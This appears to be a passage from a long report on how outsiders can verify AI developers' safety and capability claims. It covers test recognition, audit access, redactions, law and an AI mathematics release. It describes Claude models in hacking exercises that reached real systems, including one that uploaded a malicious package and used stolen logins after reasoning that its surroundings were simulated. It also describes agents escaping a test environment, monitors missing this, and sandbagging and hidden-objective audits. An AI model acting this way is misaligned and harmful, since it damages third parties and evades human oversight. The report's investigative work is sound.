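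### Models that recognise tests

Clean results on safety tests are weaker evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Much stronger models have appeared since.

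METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was that it thought Claude Opus 4.6's ability to recognise tests might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment (METR, 2026). In August, Anthropic listed a related limitation in its own report: models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

The zero-failure bound is weaker when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but sometimes does harm when it thinks a situation is real. Of 3,000 clean runs, only the 300 that it took for real use provide evidence about its failure rate in real use. The upper limit on that rate is therefore 3/300, or 1 in 100, and a million uses could contain up to 10,000 failures instead of 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the runs set no upper limit. Nobody knows what share of tests a real model recognises, and counting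 how often it mentions a test in its reasoning will give too low a number, because models don't write down everything they notice.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions can't hurt anyone. Anthropic built a simulated copy of an incident involving Mythos 5 and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, always after stating that their environment was simulated.

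They were right about that, which makes the result hard to interpret. The newer models might have stopped if they had thought the target was real, or they might have convinced themselves it wasn't. A developer that blames a bad result on the model recognising the test is making an excuse much like those that prolong the experimenter's regress. If it discounts bad results for this reason, it must also discount good results when the model may have recognised the test.

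### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

The incidents Anthropic began to disclose in July provide some evidence of how models behave when a supposed test is real. In each, a Claude model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a computer on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it did.

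Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept calling their surroundings a simulation, and the company took these statements as sincere. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's account of a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals". The company later backed away from this explanation.

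In September Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned after all. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

If the July explanation was right and Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the systems were fake, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model partway through the recorded run and editing what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the run, without the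 rest of the run. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. That falls somewhere between an honest mistake and a lie. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond finishing the exercise. The company conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said.

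In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. In another, an unreleased research model concluded that it had been given a copy of the entire internet, and it stopped when it recognised its mistake. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

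Anthropic published the complete Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge how obvious the clues were. Outsiders can't easily inspect the model's internal activity or repeat the experiments, which require running the model from the middle of a transcript. Anthropic therefore signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. AISI published its own report on the incident that occurred during its tests, so Anthropic was not the only source for what happened there.

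The agreement with METR helped even before the investigation began. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

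A search of that size is much better evidence than the first one, but it used Claude to look for Claude's failures. Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Such reasoning might also mislead the model that searches the transcripts afterwards. Checking the result with a different company's model would help, as would comparing the tested model's actions with what happened outside the test, without reading its explanation.

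Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has now added one, though it expects other gaps remain.

### What could refute a safety claim

Nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to refute a claim that the risk is low. The narrower claims in a safety case can have refuting conditions that testers can look for beforehand:

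| Narrower claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a certain kind of attack | A tester gets it to do so in a sandbox, within an agreed budget for time and computing |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in real use | Its rate of harmful actions changes by more than an agreed amount when testers change only the clues that it is in a test |
| Monitors catch nearly all harmful actions | The monitors miss more than an agreed number of harmful actions that testers have planted |
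| No model has caused a serious incident so far | Someone finds one in the records |

The agreed numbers should allow for chance. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors miss no more than 1% of harmful actions. An outside tester could plant 300 such actions, having agreed with the developer that eight or more misses would refute the claim. If the true miss rate is 1%, the monitors will miss eight or more in only about 1% of such tests. If it is 5%, they will do so in about 98%. The test's value also depends on the planted actions, which should include some with a persuasive excuse like Mythos 5's.

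The developer should also say which changes would make the claim lapse, such as a more capable model or the removal of a monitor. The developer would then have to argue its case again, though a lapse wouldn't show that the old claim was false.

Experts can disagree about whether a condition has been met even when it was named in advance. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, and it revised its threshold for that risk in its August report. METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests could no longer help much with this question, because the models had reached the top of the scale.

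## What evidence outside reviewers are allowed to see

Anyone who doubts a step in a published proof can check it without asking the author for anything. METR, by contrast, could question whether Anthropic's models had crossed the warning threshold only because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the risk report and other non-public data. Most leading AI companies keep secret their models' *weights* (the billions of numbers a model learns in training), their training data and many of their internal test results. The company decides how much of this a reviewer sees and often has a say in how much the reviewer can publish.

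### Kinds of access

The least a reviewer can have is *black-box access*, which is permission to send a model inputs and read its outputs, and nothing more. Any paying customer has that much. Other kinds of access bring other claims within reach:

| What the reviewer gets | A claim the reviewer can check | A claim still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | The product refuses a given list of dangerous requests | The model couldn't help with them if someone got around the refusals |
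| A version without refusals | The model doesn't know how to carry out a certain attack | The refusals in the public version are hard to get around |
| The model's reasoning text | The model didn't openly plan to cheat on a given test | The model had no plan that it left unwritten |
| Fine-tuning (training the model further) | A little extra training doesn't bring out a hidden ability | The company never trained the model on the test questions |
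| The weights | The company's published scores came from this model | The company trained the model in the way it describes |
| Internal documents and staff | The company ran the tests that its safety policy requires | The model will behave well in situations nobody tested |

Refusals can hide a model's capabilities. If a reviewer asks the public version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the reviewer learns that it refuses but not whether it could have answered correctly. The reviewer could find that out from a version the developer has trained not to refuse, but couldn't use that version to test how hard the public version's refusals are to bypass.

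A model's reasoning text can help reviewers explain a poor score. In 2025 METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. The system found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

Fine-tuning tests for deliberate underperformance more directly. Suppose a model gets 20% of a set of chemistry questions right, and then 80% of a fresh set after training on ten worked examples. Ten examples can't have taught it that much chemistry, so it must have known most of the material already. If the score stays low, though, the reviewer may have trained the model badly.

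The best argument for access to weights and training data comes from an experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find out what it was. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access failed. With so few teams, differences in skill might explain part of the result.

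Some claims concern a company's internal systems, which reviewers cannot test through the public product. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Interviews with staff can also reveal problems that nobody wrote down, if employees feel free to talk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the dismissed researchers warned that the firings could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts.

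Reviewers who work inside a company may still lack basic access. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

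### How much access a reviewer needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access, who can only try inputs and see the outputs, may find failures but can't easily tell what causes them, and so can't tell how far they extend. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents about how the company had built and tested the model. In the same year, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur called black-box access a necessary minimum, which is compatible with the view that auditors need more.

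Cen's later paper with Goyal and Ho treats access as one of three things an auditor can bargain for, along with data and computing power. They trained a *probe*, a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model it could see ($\ell$), how many queries it had to work with ($n$) and how large it was ($p$). The size of the probe stands in for the auditor's computing power. Let $P(\ell,n,p)$ be the best score they found with those resources. If

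$$P(\text{more access, fewer queries},\,p)=P(\text{less access, more queries},\,p),$$

the auditor can give up some access in exchange for more queries and do just as well. Whether such a trade exists turned out to depend on the task.

The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. If an auditor splits $n$ queries evenly between the groups and compares the approval rates, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt n$ when the rates are near one half, or 10 points with 100 queries and 1 point with 10,000. Seeing inside the model helps little, because the gap depends only on its outputs. In tests on small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes), more access reduced the probe's average error by only 1 to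 3 points, while more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large.

The second task was to catch a cheating developer, who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen fake response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe with access only to the model's yes-or-no decision stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had, because an honest model could have given either answer. Access to the numerical score behind the decision added 0.08 on average. A neural network processes its input in stages called layers, and access to the last hidden layer, just before the output, added another 0.06. Access to the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added a further 0.05.

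The third task, detecting lies, used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. On the same measure, the average results were roughly these:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

100 transcripts plus one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts alone. The layer that helped was the one closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger helped very little.

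The probe learned from lies that the model had told on instruction. With full access and the most data, it scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on average on other kinds. Extra transcripts often made it slightly worse on the other kinds, probably because it had become too specialised.

A reviewer with a limited budget should decide which claim to test before asking for access. If the claim is about an average over a model's outputs, the reviewer should spend the money on queries rather than on a long negotiation over the weights. If the claim is about honesty, the reviewer should first ask for access to the layer closest to the output, which provides most of the benefit and requires the company to reveal less. The reviewer should also spend some of the budget testing the detector on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on, because otherwise a score of 0.98 will give false confidence.

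The exact figures matter less than the pattern. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and some of the published charts show the best of 64 runs, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiment also didn't vary access to training data, company documents or staff.

### Levels of assurance

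Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor had to take on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which the auditor has "deep, secure access to non-public information", verifies a developer's claims, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. It counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

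At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. The second level requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. At the third and fourth levels, auditors take even less for granted and examine all relevant systems and processes. At the fourth, auditors can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect their findings. A Lean proof already comes close to that standard, because people can check it without trusting its author.

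Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm even if it is never released, for example if someone steals it or the company uses it carelessly. They also want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true.

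The paper concedes that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. There are also too few auditors, and adding more quickly could lower the quality of their work. Companies need stronger incentives to submit to audits, and without good standards an audit could become a "checkbox exercise", as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did.

### Why companies keep evidence secret

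Unlike a mathematician, who gets credit for publishing a proof, a company that publishes its training methods gives them to its competitors. Publishing some safety evidence could do worse damage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both concerns, mentioning information that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive details about computing and training. Testers who find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen shouldn't publish the prompt, but they can publish how often their attempts succeeded.

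Security is a reason to limit what reviewers hold, because each additional copy of a secret could be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents at its own organisation. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May METR caught attackers probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses. Even black-box access carries some risk, because researchers have used it to extract training data and work out features of a model's design. But that risk is a weak reason to deny reviewers access that customers already have.

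Trade secrets are the hardest to deal with, because the same information can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging a risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with past dealings, who said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, the speed at which AI is accelerating a company's research matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI, and a competitor would want to know how the company achieved it. The company has a strong case for keeping the method out of a public report, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and can read it on the premises.

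### Ways to share evidence without publishing it

The simplest remedy is a secure room. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary. Anthropic gave a METR team desks and company computers in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement reduces the risk that a file will leak, but reviewers still remember what they read.

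A third party can also check the redactions in a company's report. METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report and found the cuts justified on balance. It did the same for the Claude Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, judging the cuts by four criteria, including their scope. Reviewers can also give readers a general idea of what is missing from their own reports. METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts to its GPT-5 review. The cuts included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist, and he said none had affected the conclusions.

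A reviewer who has seen both the public and private versions of a report can notice when a true statement leaves the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement is consistent with these figures, but someone who read only that version might have imagined a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

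Checking redactions doesn't help with evidence that was never in the report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a separate non-public document containing an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from its staff survey. A reader of Anthropic's public report would see no redactions marking the absence of that material.

Reviewers who use a company's interface also need to know which model is answering them. The company can commit to a set of weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of them before the review. To show that a particular answer came from those weights, it could add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a checker verify that a computation was correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. This would stop the cheating developer in Goyal and colleagues' second task, because the developer couldn't produce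 a valid proof for the wrong input.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built a system along these lines in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), but they demonstrated it on models far smaller than those of the leading AI companies. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than running the model. The proof would also establish only which model gave the answer, so the company could still be using a more capable one internally.

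### The dispute over publishing reviews

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

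The dispute concerned *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Both would make leaks less likely, but employees might speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator limited to one company at a time has less opportunity to notice that the company's monitoring is worse than a competitor's.

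Stan (2026) reports Anthropic's and OpenAI's replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say so when the cuts were large. According to Stan, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

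Anthropic's right of approval, even if temporary, is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because new firms are the least able to refuse it. But no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic had conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), its September announcement of an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture.

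Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes noted, so reviewers can publish their conclusions but may have to leave out supporting evidence.

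In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after 11 weeks of work, including interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

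Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about 2, so they have to trust its judgment, much as Gasarch trusted the nine mathematicians about how OpenAI's model had found its proof.

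METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers how much of the argument is missing, which they couldn't have known if the sensitive parts had been removed without notice, but it doesn't let anyone recheck the result.

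### The law in force

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, the most widely used kind, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't simply refuse these inspectors, as it can refuse METR. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may prevent the Commission from inspecting some of the riskiest work.

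California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to give auditors access. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

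SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow and mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test, did not trigger a mandatory report.

### Proposed laws

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would go further than SB 53 by requiring audits of frontier AI companies across the United States. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to introduce it again.

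Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, whereas Brundage and colleagues want a system of accreditation. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be difficult if most of the evidence was inside the company. The draft would also override some state laws, a part that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

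## Who gains from a claim and who pays for checking it

Even a reviewer with full access needs weeks to check a claim, and somebody has to pay for that time. The developer gets much of the benefit on the day it announces the claim, before outsiders have had time to check it. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026 was an extreme case, because the company published far more than the people able to check the papers could read.

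### The release of 6 October 2026

An internal OpenAI model wrote the papers, which cover most areas of mathematics. OpenAI grouped them under 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, counted 377 claimed proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

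The most famous result is about the zeta function. The zeros that matter for the Riemann hypothesis have real parts between 0 and 1, and until October nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width inside that range. OpenAI's paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

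Many specialists had similar reactions to the results in their own fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the group theorist Xiaolei Wu describes waking up to a list of almost all the major open problems in his area. Roman Sauer found that the model had used one of his own favourite tricks on two problems that "could not be farther apart". Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that the release clearly included major advances.

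OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on it. The company had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

The main complaint was about the work of checking the papers rather than errors in them. An algebraic topologist told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians now had to either check everything OpenAI produced or concede that it had proved all the conjectures, and that "we simply don't have the resources to correct the record". Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that a referee typically spends eight to ten hours checking a paper. At nine hours each, 722 papers would take about 6,500 hours, or more than three years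 of full-time work for one person. The model's successful attempts took about 1,100 hours of thinking time.

Nine hours is surely too low for these papers. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first impression, that the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked GPT-6 Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to do, and the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer her.

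Mihalis Dafermos, who works on the mathematics of black holes at Princeton, had a different problem. He couldn't point to a specific flaw in the papers in his area because they were too vague to count as proofs. A mathematician who submitted such a paper to a journal would have to rewrite it. Authors normally also give talks and answer questions, as Wiles did when Katz got stuck on his proof. OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author and did not submit its papers to journals, so no editor was looking for referees.

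### The boycott call and the advisers' recommendations

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians that includes Peter Scholze, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

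Aaronson, a computer scientist who is married to Moshkovitz, replied that anyone may try to solve an open problem, even a hated corporation. He added that the association had given no reason why holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and that nobody could enforce such a rule once ordinary subscribers had equally good models. He is right that mathematicians don't own their open problems, but that doesn't answer the topologist's complaint. A company can be entitled to solve a problem and still leave an unreasonable amount of work to others.

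The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had proposed a way of dividing that work a week before the release. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, came together after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. Its principle is that a company releasing mathematics that nobody understands must take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand it. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only some of it:

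| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | Declined, saying that such testing helps it develop tools for scientists |
| Search the literature for related ideas and write the proofs up readably | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Deposit the papers somewhere no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
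| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Provide money that existing non-profit bodies would distribute | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, with details to follow |

OpenAI had given an overall figure that implies its model produced a result for about 9% of the problems it tried. Henry Wilton, a mathematician who cared about at least a dozen problems on the list, still complained two days after the release that the company had not shared its failure rate. His estimate that it would take months to go through the proofs he cared about is harder to dismiss.

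Ten days after the release, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) said the release contained "astonishing and important mathematics" and showed "a remarkable disregard for readers". Both seem true. The disregard is a bigger problem because the results are good, and mathematicians can't simply ignore papers that are probably right.

### What a random sample could show

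Checking a random sample is enough to estimate how many of the 722 papers are wrong. Suppose an independent group picked 60 at random, checked them thoroughly and found no fatal errors. As with a safety test that finds no failures, the largest plausible error rate would be about 3/60, or 5%, which would still allow about 36 faulty papers among the 722. If the checkers missed 30% of the fatal errors in the papers they read, that limit would rise to about 52.

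Sampling can measure an error rate but is a poor way to find particular errors. A random sample of 60 papers would have had a 77% chance of including none of the three that OpenAI withdrew. Anyone who wants to use a particular theorem still has to check it.

The papers also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has solutions. The version in the release concerns solutions that are fractions, and its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. A checker who read only those 62 pages might miss a mistake in one of those results and pass a paper that was wrong. The sample therefore has to include any unproven results that the chosen papers rely on.

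Manufacturers' customers have long used samples to decide whether to accept a shipment or send it back. Mathematicians could similarly agree to start on a release only if no more than one of 60 sampled papers had a serious fault. A release in which 1% of the papers were faulty would pass about 88% of the time, whereas one in which 10% were faulty would pass only about 1.4% of the time. A company that expected this test would have a good reason to correct its papers before releasing them. For the test to work, somebody other than the company would have to draw the sample, and a paper too vague to check would have to count as faulty. Otherwise, a company could pass by writing vague papers like the ones Dafermos read.

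### When it pays to announce

OpenAI and its competitors gain customers, investors and recruits from impressive results. The *Leiden Declaration*, an open letter on AI and mathematics that more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed by August, warned that AI companies had a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, as The Next Web reported. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely someone is to expose a false claim and what happens to the company if someone does.

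Suppose a claim has probability $p$ of being true. If it is false, outsiders expose it with probability $q$. The company gains $B$ from a claim that stands, whether or not it is true, and loses $C$ if someone exposes it. The expected payoff from announcing is

$$pB+(1-p)\big[(1-q)B-qC\big].$$

As an illustration, let $p=0.5$, $B=1$ and $C=3$. If outsiders expose one false claim in five ($q=0.2$), the payoff is 0.6, so the company benefits from announcing a claim that is as likely to be false as true. If they expose four in five ($q=0.8$), the payoff is −0.6, and the company is better off keeping quiet. The break-even point is $q=0.5$.

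If the company checked its own work first and raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, its payoff would rise by 0.32 when $q$ is 0.2 and by 1.28 when $q$ is 0.8. Weak outside checking therefore lets false claims survive and leaves the company with little reason to look for its own mistakes. Releasing hundreds of papers at once weakens outside checking, since the same few specialists have to divide their time among more claims.

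The calculation changes if the public gives no credit until somebody has checked a claim. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, objects that people were calling the October problems "solved" on the day of the release, before mathematicians could verify anything. Daniel Litt proposed treating the papers as something like "raw data" for the time being. Suppose the public took that advice, and that $q$ is the chance that someone checks a claim and reaches the right verdict, whether the claim is true or false. An unchecked claim now earns nothing, so the payoff is

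$$q\big[pB-(1-p)C\big].$$

| When the company gets credit | Chance the claim is true | Payoff with few checks ($q=0.2$) | Payoff with many checks ($q=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On announcement | 50% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| On announcement | 90% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| After a check | 50% | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| After a check | 90% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

If a company gets credit as soon as it announces a result, even a careful company is slightly better off if nobody checks. Withholding credit until the result has been checked would let a careful company gain from the check, and it might reasonably pay for one. This delay may be the easiest reform, because it only requires journalists, investors and other mathematicians to be patient. The wait would be short for a claim that comes with a complete Lean proof of the right statement.

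The model leaves out a lot. It treats a claim as either true or false, whereas many of the October papers are probably correct but very hard to read. It also treats $C$ as fixed, but OpenAI's prompt withdrawals brought it some awkward headlines and did little damage to the other 719 papers. That seems about right, because a company that suffered as much for admitting a mistake as for being caught in one would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

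### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will reveal unfavourable evidence even if nobody forces them to.

Suppose each company's model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common. A company can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. If customers assume that silent companies have the average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The companies that remain silent then average 25, so customers lower their estimate, and those above 25 publish too. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can assume that a silent company's score is 0.

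The argument fails if proving a score is expensive. Suppose an audit costs a company as much as losing 20 points. If all companies below some score $x$ stay silent, customers will assume a silent company scores $x/2$. A company at $x$ gains by publishing only if $x-20$ is more than $x/2$, so $x$ must be above 40. Companies from 0 to 40 therefore stay silent, and customers can't tell a mediocre model from a terrible one.

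It also fails if customers can't verify what a company publishes, because a company with a score of 10 can then announce 90. Customers can't verify much of the evidence for safety claims, since only the company can see it. They may not even know whether there is anything to disclose. A company that has never tested its model for some danger publishes nothing, just like one that tested it and withheld a bad result. A company may also have a good reason to stay silent, such as keeping instructions for a weapon from people who would misuse them.

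People don't seem to be suspicious enough of silence, even in simple conditions. In a laboratory game that the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and another player guessed it. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, and the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers on average. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report could easily have made the same mistake about the examples missing from its public version.

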